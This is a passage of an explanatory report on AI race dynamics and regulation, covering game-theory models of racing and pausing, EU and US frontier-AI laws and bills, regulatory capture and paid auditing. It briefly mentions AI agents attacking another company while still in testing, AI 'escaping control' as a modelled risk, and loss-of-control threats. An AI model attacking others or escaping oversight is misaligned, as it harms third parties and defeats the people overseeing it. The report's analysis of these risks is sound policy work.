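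The lower limit depends on how much speed a developer gains by neglecting safety. If a company gained speed only by moving to other work the 6% of research compute that Anthropic gave to safety in its sample week, *s* would be about 1.06, and regulation would be worthwhile for the racers once the chance of disaster passed 6%. Tests and delayed releases also slow a developer down, so *s* is probably higher.

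Weak penalties may achieve little in a short race. In one of the model's examples, unsafe teams dominate even though the chance of disaster is 60% and inspectors catch unsafe work half the time. A team that gets caught loses only that round's income and can still win the prize. Han and colleagues' result therefore supports rules that put the prize itself at risk, such as a power to block releases.

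More competitors also strengthen the case for regulation, because one reckless team is enough to tempt the others to follow. With many teams, there are no conditions under which companies become safe without help. In a very long race, however, steady income matters more than the distant prize, so teams may be too cautious for their own good when the danger is low. Han and colleagues find that less monitoring would make teams better off in that case.

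But "better off" here refers only to the teams, and a disaster could also hurt outsiders. In the 20% row, two unsafe teams together earn 20 points more than two safe ones. In the model, the harm to outsiders outweighs this gain if the harm from each disaster is greater than a third of the prize's value. Regulation can therefore be worthwhile for society even when the companies would prefer an unregulated race.

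The model also assigns a safe team no payoff when its reckless rival suffers a disaster. In reality, the safe team might go on to win, which would make caution more attractive. Nobody knows the real chance of disaster well enough to be confident which row describes today's developers.

### When a low standard makes things worse

A rule can also fail because it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a developer that builds a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it for settings such as hospitals. Both can make the product safer, and they share the revenue.

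In the simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company pays the square of its improvement. Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer raises safety from 0 to 0.25, and the specialist then raises it to 0.5. Each company gets 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below its current 0.5. The developer can then stop spending on safety, knowing that the law will force the specialist to supply all of it. The product's final safety level falls to 0.49. The developer earns 0.245 and the specialist only 0.0049, barely enough to keep it in business.

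That drop is small, but by the paper's formulas any required level between 0.375 and 0.5 would also reduce safety when revenue is split equally. A level just above 0.375 would reduce it by a quarter. A requirement below 0.375 would change nothing, because the developer would rather keep investing than rely on a specialist that does so little.

The result is much better if the regulator also sets a standard for the developer. If it requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. The companies could not reach this result through an informal promise, because once the developer had done its share, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it had promised. This is one reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation.

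Laufer and colleagues assume that safer products earn more, which is least plausible for rare catastrophes. Their model also has no rival developers. It is therefore more useful for deciding who in the supply chain should have a duty than for deciding how fast AI should advance. For example, a weak rule for hospitals and banks that use AI could do harm if the developer of the underlying AI had no duties of its own.

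### The laws already in place

The main laws on advanced AI apply to developers. They identify the most powerful models partly by whether training used more than a set number of calculations, such as 10²⁶.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers that offer these models in the EU, with extra duties generally above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model. Above the threshold, also test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
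| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety plan, describe new models, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, under similar thresholds | Publish and follow a safety plan, and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |

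Illinois adopted a related law, SB 315, in 2026. That June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described all three state laws as transparency legislation that Anthropic had supported.

The fines vary widely relative to what the companies earn. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than $11 billion, or about $120 million a day. A $1 million fine is roughly 12 minutes of that revenue, and the largest European fine is about 11 days. A small fine may persuade a company to publish a document that costs little to write, but it would not persuade one to give up a lead worth billions.

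Unlike the state laws, EU law also lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and demand access to test it. Developers therefore risk more than a fine, provided the Commission is willing to use this power against a popular product.

None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop AI. The thresholds only determine which developers have duties. A company that has met those duties can use as much computing power as it can afford.

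### From disclosure to certification

In the essay, Amodei explains why Anthropic previously asked for little more than transparency. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed laws might have created pointless work and missed the main risks. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own voluntary policy. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for stricter rules, largely because of what the model Claude Mythos Preview could do in cybersecurity.

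Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified outsiders would test every AI model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, or reverse its release. Amodei wants to limit this power to the four dangers and protect it from political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or private organisations that the government licenses, though licensed testers might come to serve the interests of the companies they assess.

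Certification would remove much of the reward for rushing out an unsafe model. But an AI developer could still build its next model as fast as it liked while waiting for a certificate, just as an aircraft maker can design its next plane. Aircraft certification is also a poor guide to regulating internal use, because a plane in a hangar poses little danger to the public, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked another company while OpenAI was still testing them. The June proposal therefore mainly addresses whether a released model is safe. Amodei did not call for limits on the pace of development until September.

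### What Congress is considering

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duties. Companies at each level also have the duties of the levels below.

| Developer | Added duties |
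|---|---|
| Any developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, pass a yearly audit and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Give a licensed outside organisation continuous access to assess the company's safeguards |

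Including internal use matters because an outside assessor could learn about a danger before the company released the model. The assessor would judge whether, with the precautions in place, the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic here means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The assessment would therefore count harm to outsiders, which developers leave out of their own calculations.

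If the assessor decided that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, though the secretary could renew a final order if there was new evidence. The developer could challenge an order in a hearing and then in court.

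Most violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day, but defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day. Even the larger fine might not deter a company by itself, because a new model that raised Anthropic's revenue by a tenth would bring in about $12 million a day. The bill therefore also makes willful defiance a crime, which should worry executives more than the fine.

An emergency order would slow only the developer that received it. Its rivals could carry on, so the order would be more like a pause by one company than a common limit. Every developer would still have a reason to avoid receiving one. The summary describes no similar power to stop a model whose danger is serious but not imminent, even if the assessor thinks the risk outweighs the benefits.

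Trahan released a revised outline on 19 November. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, where AI does most of the work of developing its own successors. Officials would learn more about one of the things most likely to speed up the race, but these requirements alone would not let them limit it. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

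Senators have discussed a broader power, which would let the government block certain unsafe AI models from release. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Companies could appeal to a federal court. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating the draft with Democrat Amy Klobuchar in September. They had published no text and still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should test the models.

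This draft would affect the race differently from the FRONTIER Act. With the power to block unsafe models, the government could act before a danger became imminent, and every leading developer would know in advance that an unsafe model might never reach the market. After an accident, courts could also use the duty of care to decide whether a developer had been negligent. But if the duty is vague, companies may not know what it requires until a court rules.

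Other proposals would directly slow AI development. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September, would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place.

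A pause of this kind would bind every company in the United States, including those unwilling to pause, as the argument for government requires. It would also be blunt, because its length under the Sanders-Casar bill would depend on how soon politicians set up an agency. A dispute over the agency's budget could prolong the pause without making any model safer.

### Should Washington override the states?

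Congress also has to decide whether federal law should preempt, or override, state laws on the same matter. A single national standard would spare companies from following different rules in each state. But if it were weaker than the state laws it replaced, companies could end up with fewer duties than before.

Schruers argues that differing state rules are costly, especially for small businesses, and that states may define AI products differently. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by CCIA's chief economist that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects if companies adopt AI faster. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind. State lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and passed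 131.

The burden of complying with different state laws is a weaker argument for national rules when the rules apply only to frontier developers, because these companies spend billions on AI and the laws in California and New York already resemble each other. A better reason for national rules is that a catastrophe would affect more than one state. If one state blocked a model, the developer might have to delay its release everywhere, so that state's officials would in effect decide for the whole country.

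Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, accepts part of this. At a panel discussion Keith covered, he said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states should keep control of matters like children's safety and fraud. But he opposes a long freeze on state laws, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His own bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

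The White House has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to form a group to challenge such laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the authority to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

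Lawsuits can still pressure a state. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, and Colorado replaced it before any court had ruled. The privacy centre complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

Proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws have become narrower over the year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. Its federal duties included transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. But a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the preemption. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American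 Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* reports that the co-chairs of a House commission on AI also rejected the draft as a basis for discussion.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act was more limited. States could not impose new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. They could still regulate the companies and people who use AI. Based on Laufer and colleagues' model, this division may have a weakness. If the federal duties for developers were too light, states would have little room to strengthen them and might put the burden on users of AI instead, where a weak standard can reduce safety.

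Trahan's November outline would replace this with "floor preemption". The federal law would set a minimum and override only weaker state laws. A state could therefore respond to a new danger before Congress did. But a floor might leave much of the variation between states that companies wanted to get rid of.

It may also be hard to tell which law is more protective. For example, a state might require developers to publish detailed test results that a federal law allowed them to keep secret. The state law would give the public more information but might also help someone misuse the model. Courts would have to decide such cases if Congress did not settle them in the federal law itself.

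Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. A company would then gain little by choosing one state over another, and states would have less reason to write their own rules. But neither he nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January.

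## How might government steering fail?

A government can do what companies cannot, but only if its officials want to restrain AI developers and know how to do it. Critics doubt both conditions. Regulation may end up serving the companies it should restrain, and officials may know too little or act too late. Governments may also want to win the AI race themselves, and a state that controls the most powerful AI may misuse it.

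### Rules that suit the industry

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the industry it should restrain. In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for its benefit.

Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million consumers $10 a year and earns five companies $200 million each. Hardly any consumers will campaign over $10, but each company can afford to employ lobbyists all year. According to the economics publication ProMarket (2021), Stigler thought that small, well-informed groups of producers would usually beat large, unorganised groups of consumers.

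Stigler also thought that industries would generally prefer protection from new rivals to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. When he wrote in 1971, the board that regulated American airlines had not let a new major airline start since 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

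AI rules could keep newcomers out even if nobody intended it. If audits and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic could cover this with about four hours of its mid-2026 revenue, while a start-up with sales of $40 million would spend half its revenue. The economist Sam Peltzman sees this pattern in other industries (summarised in Conversable Economist, 2022). Large drug companies can pay for the tests required for new medicines more easily than small ones can, and many smaller banks disappeared after the American banking reforms of 2010. Peltzman accepts that rules like these may still do more good than harm.

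*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers AI regulation especially prone to capture, because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Other groups could also try to capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the interests of lawyers, universities, media companies and many others, who might want a central regulator to protect them from it.

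The usual reply is to exempt small companies. California's SB 53 reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the start-up in the example would escape them. A company just above that threshold would pay 4% of its revenue. Politicians often favour small firms anyway, as Stigler himself observed. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it let the smallest refineries import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%.

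A law that exempts the makers of the best open models could put them in the lead. Compute thresholds also become outdated as better algorithms let companies build equally capable models with less computing power. Lawmakers therefore have to balance protecting newcomers against covering every serious competitor.

It is hard to measure how much regulatory capture there has been so far. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length, while universities, public bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. If companies were winning by overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little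 sign of companies capturing regulators this way through comments alone.

Companies can also influence a government more privately. In August or September 2026 (accounts differ), the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company separately called Trump about a proposed oversight body for AI. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the proposal then disappeared. According to the policy writer Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express, the callers objected that the body would entrench the three leading developers. So companies used the fear of regulatory capture to argue against regulation. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that, a few weeks later, Zuckerberg helped shape the voluntary White House accord.

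The theory therefore gives a reason to be suspicious of both some rules that AI companies support and decisions not to regulate, since an industry that can block regulation doesn't need to capture it. The industry is also too divided for a simple account of capture. Sinha points out that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and a regulator doesn't usually punish a company that has captured it.

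### What officials don't know

Well-intentioned officials may still write bad rules. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that legislatures and regulators struggle to turn broad aims into technical requirements quickly enough. For example, Anthropic's quick biology tests stopped being informative as its models improved. A company can replace such a test in a week, but if a legislature had written it into law, developers might have had to keep running it for years.

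A government can learn more by employing its own testers. In November 2023 Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute, on the principle that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI systems. The United States gave similar work to its national standards agency. A public institute can check a company's claims without relying on the company's own tests, and it has no product to sell. But it can't test a model without access to it, and Hadfield and Clark note that neither country required developers to use its evaluation tools.

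In May 2026 Trump nearly signed an order under which companies would have volunteered their most advanced models for testing by federal agencies up to 90 days before release. Some companies wanted to cut this to 14 days, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. A company that waited the full 90 days could have lost its lead to one that had not volunteered.

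Trump cancelled the signing a few hours before the ceremony, saying that he disliked the draft and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The Decoder reports that calls from Musk, Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks were decisive. Musk replied that he had spoken to Trump only after the decision and did not know what the order contained, according to the Greek news site Enikos.gr. The episode shows that officials may stay ignorant because a president chooses not to let them learn more.

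### Paying private companies to check

Hadfield and Clark propose a regulatory market, in which private organisations do the checking but the government decides what they must achieve. Clark works at Anthropic, so a follower of Stigler might want to examine the idea closely. For biological weapons, it would work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as high confidence that a model will not help a terrorist group make a weapon.
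2. It licenses several private checkers that can show that their methods achieve this.
3. Every developer of advanced models must hire one of them, but can choose which.
4. The government tests the checkers' results and can suspend or revoke their licences.

Officials would not have to design each test. A panel of experts would judge what counted as "high confidence" and revise its guidance as it learned more. Competing on price and efficiency would give checkers a reason to invent better tests, and they could raise private investment to pay for the research.

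The public would still decide how safe AI has to be, at least through its government. Hadfield and Clark think some standards can be left to engineers, because everyone agrees that a steamboat's boiler should not explode. But people disagree about how much risk to accept in exchange for faster progress in AI, and they can't vote out an industry committee.

Developers may choose lenient checkers, so a checker that finds problems and delays a release may lose its customer to one that finds none. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how the government could prevent this by paying checkers. Thorough work costs a checker 1 point more than lax work. Developers can see how thorough their checker is, and in the case that matters most, they behave safely if it is thorough and cut corners if it is lax. The table uses an invented government payment of 2 points.

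| When the government pays | Profit of a thorough checker | Profit of a lax checker |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 2 |
| Only when the checker catches unsafe work | −1 | 0 |
| Always, unless the checker misses unsafe work | 1 | 0 |

Rewarding a checker for catching unsafe work fails because a thorough checker frightens developers into behaving well, then has nothing to catch and earns no reward. Bova and colleagues recommend paying the checker for keeping developers' work safe instead.

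However, that row assumes that the government discovers everything a lax checker misses. If it discovers only half, the lax checker earns an average of 1 point, the same as the thorough one. So although a regulatory market reduces how much officials have to know, the government still needs experts who can find dangers that a private checker overlooked.

Two earlier failures show what can happen when nobody properly supervises those who do the checking. Credit rating agencies gave misleading ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when they were largely protected from lawsuits and had no formal government oversight. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to supervise it. Amodei bases his plan for certifying AI on the same agency.

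Another difficulty is that there are few frontier developers. A checker with five equal customers loses a fifth of its income when one leaves, so it has a strong reason to please each of them. Hadfield and Clark admit that two or three developers could not support a competitive market. Such a market may work better for the many companies that use AI in banking or medicine than for the few that build the most powerful models.

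### What California adopted

California adopted parts of this idea in two laws enacted on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets these organisations take money from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

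AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may check an AI company's controls for compliance with state law. Auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier draft would have extended the job-seeking ban for 12 months after the audit.

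Together, the laws provide something like the licences in a regulatory market, but not the other parts. Neither sets a level of safety that models must reach, and SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a checker. The office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, called it a "voluntary flexible framework". A mid-2026 analysis by the California Assembly described a more ambitious version with a state commission and an "advanced safety standard", but lawmakers later removed both.

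A developer may still want an audit in case someone sues it. Under SB 813, a court can take an audit into account, but the audit does not settle the case. This gives developers some reason to hire an auditor whose work would impress a judge. The incentive is weaker for a harm that has never happened and may never reach a court.

The laws also illustrate both earlier objections. SB 813 requires the agency to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, which gives officials expertise but also the industry a say in the rules. And the criteria may not come until almost 16 months after the governor signed the bill. If the lead on Epoch AI's index keeps changing as often as it did between early 2024 and mid-2026, it will change nine or ten times before then.

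### When the government wants to win

A state may want its own companies to win the AI race as much as they do, in which case it has little reason to slow them down. That would weaken the case for government steering, which assumes that the state is not itself competing.

The White House has opposed even a state bill that would not have limited the speed of research. Utah's HB 286, which died after the White House called it "unfixable", would have required safety plans and incident reports, given whistleblowers a right to sue, and made a child-protection plan compulsory for widely used chatbots. A committee of the Republican-controlled Utah House approved it without dissent, but on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, still beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary that June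 with 69.5% of the vote, Broadband Breakfast reported.

Sinha quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." At the end of September, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology and added that "we're leading by a lot", according to the Associated Press. In the payoff tables, a president who thinks the winner gets everything will find it hard to justify holding back. But a large lead would make it safer to slow down, because the country could give up some of its lead to take precautions and still be ahead. Anthropic uses the same reasoning in its policy, which promises to delay if the company has a significant lead.

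The government has also made decisions that are hard to explain as attempts to beat China. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues.

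The sales could help Chinese developers catch up, which was Trump's stated reason for cancelling the May testing order, although they could also keep those developers dependent on American technology. If winning mattered above everything else, the administration should probably have been more reluctant to sell. A simpler explanation, based on Stigler's theory, is that the industry wanted the sales and had better access to the president than anyone who opposed them. The effect may have been small so far, because none of the approved chips had shipped by May and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

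The best reply is that different parts of a government have different aims. California and New York passed their laws despite the White House's hostility to state regulation. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of a House committee, made the figures on chip sales public. In November, after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. Even the White House accord left open the possibility of making its voluntary steps law, according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026).

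State regulation works better for requiring disclosure than for limiting how fast companies develop AI. States can require companies to publish safety plans even if the president objects, at least until a federal law overrides them. They would find it much harder to slow the whole industry if the national government wants it to go faster.

### Who should hold the power?

The most serious danger may come from a government that succeeds in controlling AI. Rulers have always depended on officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI systems could do their work, a ruler might need far fewer people to cooperate. The same systems could watch the population or attack opponents' computers.

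Even a government that owns no AI can abuse its power to regulate it. An official who can block a model could delay one from a company that had criticised the president, or quickly approve one from a political donor. According to The Decoder, Sacks objected to the May order partly because he feared that voluntary tests would become compulsory in practice and that future administrations would misuse them.

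There are already signs of how much pressure governments can put on AI companies. When Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026, the board said it did not intend to bring him back, but it reversed that decision within a week after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. The Chinese government has a more formal hold on companies. Hadfield and Clark explain that private companies in China must have an internal Communist Party organisation, which lets the party see what they are developing and perhaps influence it.

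But if the government stays out, a few companies hold the power instead. They have no police or courts, and their customers can leave, but the public can't vote their leaders out, and at Anthropic even outside shareholders won't be able to. Private ownership also wouldn't keep a government from getting AI, since officials can buy access or pressure the owners. An alliance between a president and one dominant company could be more dangerous than either alone.

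Courts, legislatures and divided control can each reduce these dangers, though all have weaknesses:

- **Courts** can make officials prove that a model meets a legal definition of danger, and can overturn an order meant to punish a critic. But a company that wins after six months may already have lost its lead. Short time limits help, like the 45 days for a provisional order in the FRONTIER Act.
- **Legislatures** can cut an agency's budget, demand its records and question its officials in public. Democrats have promised to investigate the chip sales and Trump's intervention at Nvidia when they take control of Congress. A legislature run by the president's allies may be less curious.
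- **Divided control** means that nobody can both judge a model and profit from the judgment. For example, one body could test it and another decide whether to block it, while neither was allowed to use it. The two would still need to act quickly in an emergency.

Keeping several independent developers would prevent any one person from controlling all the best AI. But in the race models, more competitors usually mean more risk. A single national project would have no domestic rival to race against, but whoever ran it would have enormous power. Holding several separate developers to a common limit is one way to avoid both problems, if the limit can be enforced.

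A government that runs its own AI project can use the models it builds, while a regulator that blocks a model gains some power over its developer but not the model's abilities. The fear of tyranny is therefore a much stronger argument against a state-run AI project than against safety testing.

### Which objections apply to every government?

These objections become harder to answer as a law becomes more ambitious. A law that only made large developers publish their safety plans and report incidents could answer most of them, since it would cost newcomers nothing, require little technical knowledge and give officials few ways to punish their enemies. It would also do little to slow the race. A shared limit on capability research could reduce the danger far more, but officials would need to know where to set it and have the power to enforce it, and companies would have a stronger reason to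 lobby for exceptions.

Some of the problems with government steering also apply to companies. Developers know their own models better than officials do, but neither can reliably measure the chance of a catastrophe, and developers are under even more direct pressure to race. Government ignorance is a good reason to let developers or private checkers design the tests, but a weaker reason to let developers decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

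No regulatory design can make up for a government that doesn't want to enforce its own rules. Hadfield and Clark concede this about regulatory markets, and it applies equally to audits, fines and emergency orders. Voters in a democracy may eventually replace an unwilling government, so this objection is strongest where the danger could arrive before they do.

Foreign competition is a problem even for a government that is honest, well informed and willing to act. The government can slow every developer within its reach, but if it believes a rival state will use the time to get ahead, it faces the same choice as a company deciding whether to slow down alone.

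## Can rival governments slow down together?

National rules don't bind foreign companies, which can catch up while a country's own developers slow down. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, starts with the common rule that almost stopped capability research in the three-developer model and adds a foreign rival. The rival starts six months behind, keeps racing, and overtakes the restrained country after about 14 months.

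A badly designed national rule can make the world less safe. In Gan's model, capping the risk that the leading country's developers may run each month lowers the probability that that country's AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But the global probability rises from 80% to 97%, because the cap slows development mostly towards the end, when models are most dangerous, and this gives the rival time to reach the same level with less safety knowledge. A rule that holds capability research to 5% of compute throughout and reserves 25% for safety lowers the global probability to 41%, with about three quarters of the remaining danger coming from the rival.

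The leading country may still have some room to slow down alone. *America First*, a Substack essay, raises this possibility for the United States, arguing that no other country can produce a frontier model. But the lead may be small. A Stanford report cited in Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in one popular ranking in March.

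In Gan's model, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress by picking up the leader's ideas. It therefore slows down as it draws closer, and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the leader uses those 12 months for safety research, the global probability of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. A joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27%. But a joint pause can last longer. Two years of joint pause lower the probability to 7%, while a leader that paused alone for two years would lose its lead.

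These figures assume that the first country to build AI that outperforms every human expert can protect everyone from the other country's AI. If it can't, a two-year joint pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, because the other country eventually finishes its own AI with weaker safeguards. In that case, an agreement would have to cover how both countries resume development as well as when they stop.

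### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Edward Roussel and colleagues ask when a state would choose to pause in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which has not yet undergone peer review. They imagine two states that both want superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost all economically useful work. Each can race, or pause to make its AI as safe as possible. The choice depends on four things:

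- the capability gap, which makes the leading state more likely to win if both make the same choice
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 if losing is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything
- the cost of losing control of the AI, *C*, which both states suffer and which can be greater than the benefit of winning
- uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, *σ*, which makes both a lead and a burst of speed less decisive.

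Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, at 0.1 on the model's scale. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a loss of control −*C*. If a state races and wins, its AI has a 15% chance of escaping control.

If both pause, each wins half the time and expects 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises to 82%, so it expects

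0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

This is more than 0.5 when *C* is below about 1.6, and a state will then race even if it knows its rival is pausing.

A state whose rival is already racing needs a much stronger reason to pause. Racing too would raise its chance of a safe win from 18% to 42.5%, but would raise the chance of catastrophe only from 12% to 15%, because the rival would probably have won with unsafe AI anyway. So the state will pause only if *C* is above about 8.9.

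For other cases, let *r* be the risk from racing and *q* the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state pauses alongside a rival that pauses if

*C* ≥ (*W*/*r*)(1 − *e*^(−*r*/*σ*))*q* − 1

and pauses even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ ((1 − *r*)*W*/*r*)(*e*^(*r*/*σ*) − 1)*q* − 1

The table applies these formulas to equal states and to a leader that would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. The names come from Roussel and colleagues.

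| Outcome | Equal states | Leader with an 88% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both race ("Preemption") | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise race ("Trust") | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| The leader pauses and the follower races ("Subversion") | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause ("Safe Harmony") | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

The Trust row is an assurance game. In the Subversion row, the leader will probably win anyway and doesn't want to add to the danger. The follower would win 12% of the time if both paused, but 38% if it raced while the leader paused.

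The value of winning makes a big difference. If the winner's advantage is 0.5 instead of 1, equal states can pause together once *C* reaches 0.3. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that American leaders talk as if the advantage were at its maximum. It quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead in AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts this. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also determine power. If governments agreed with him, they could reach a pause without becoming any more afraid of AI.

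The 15% risk is a judgment. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which the typical researcher puts the chance of human extinction at around 5%, while 38% to 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale. In an older survey, the estimated chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%. None of the surveys covered two states racing each other. If racing brought the same gain in speed at a 5% risk, equal states would need a *C* of 6.8 to pause together, compared with 1.6 at a 15% risk. At a 30% risk, they would need 0.3. Two governments that agree on how terrible a catastrophe would be could therefore still disagree about pausing if they estimate the risk differently.

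Roussel and colleagues limit the game to two states because so few have the computing power and talent to compete. That seems reasonable for a short pause. During a long one, a third state could catch up, so the first two would have to include it in the pause or resume before it overtook them. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder. They also note that a government isn't a single player, since an American president has to think about the next election.

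A "pause" in the model is also milder than a permanent ban, since one of the states still wins in the end, but more safely. Under a permanent ban neither would win, so a leading state confident of winning would give up more by signing.

### Do the reasons for racing argue against it?

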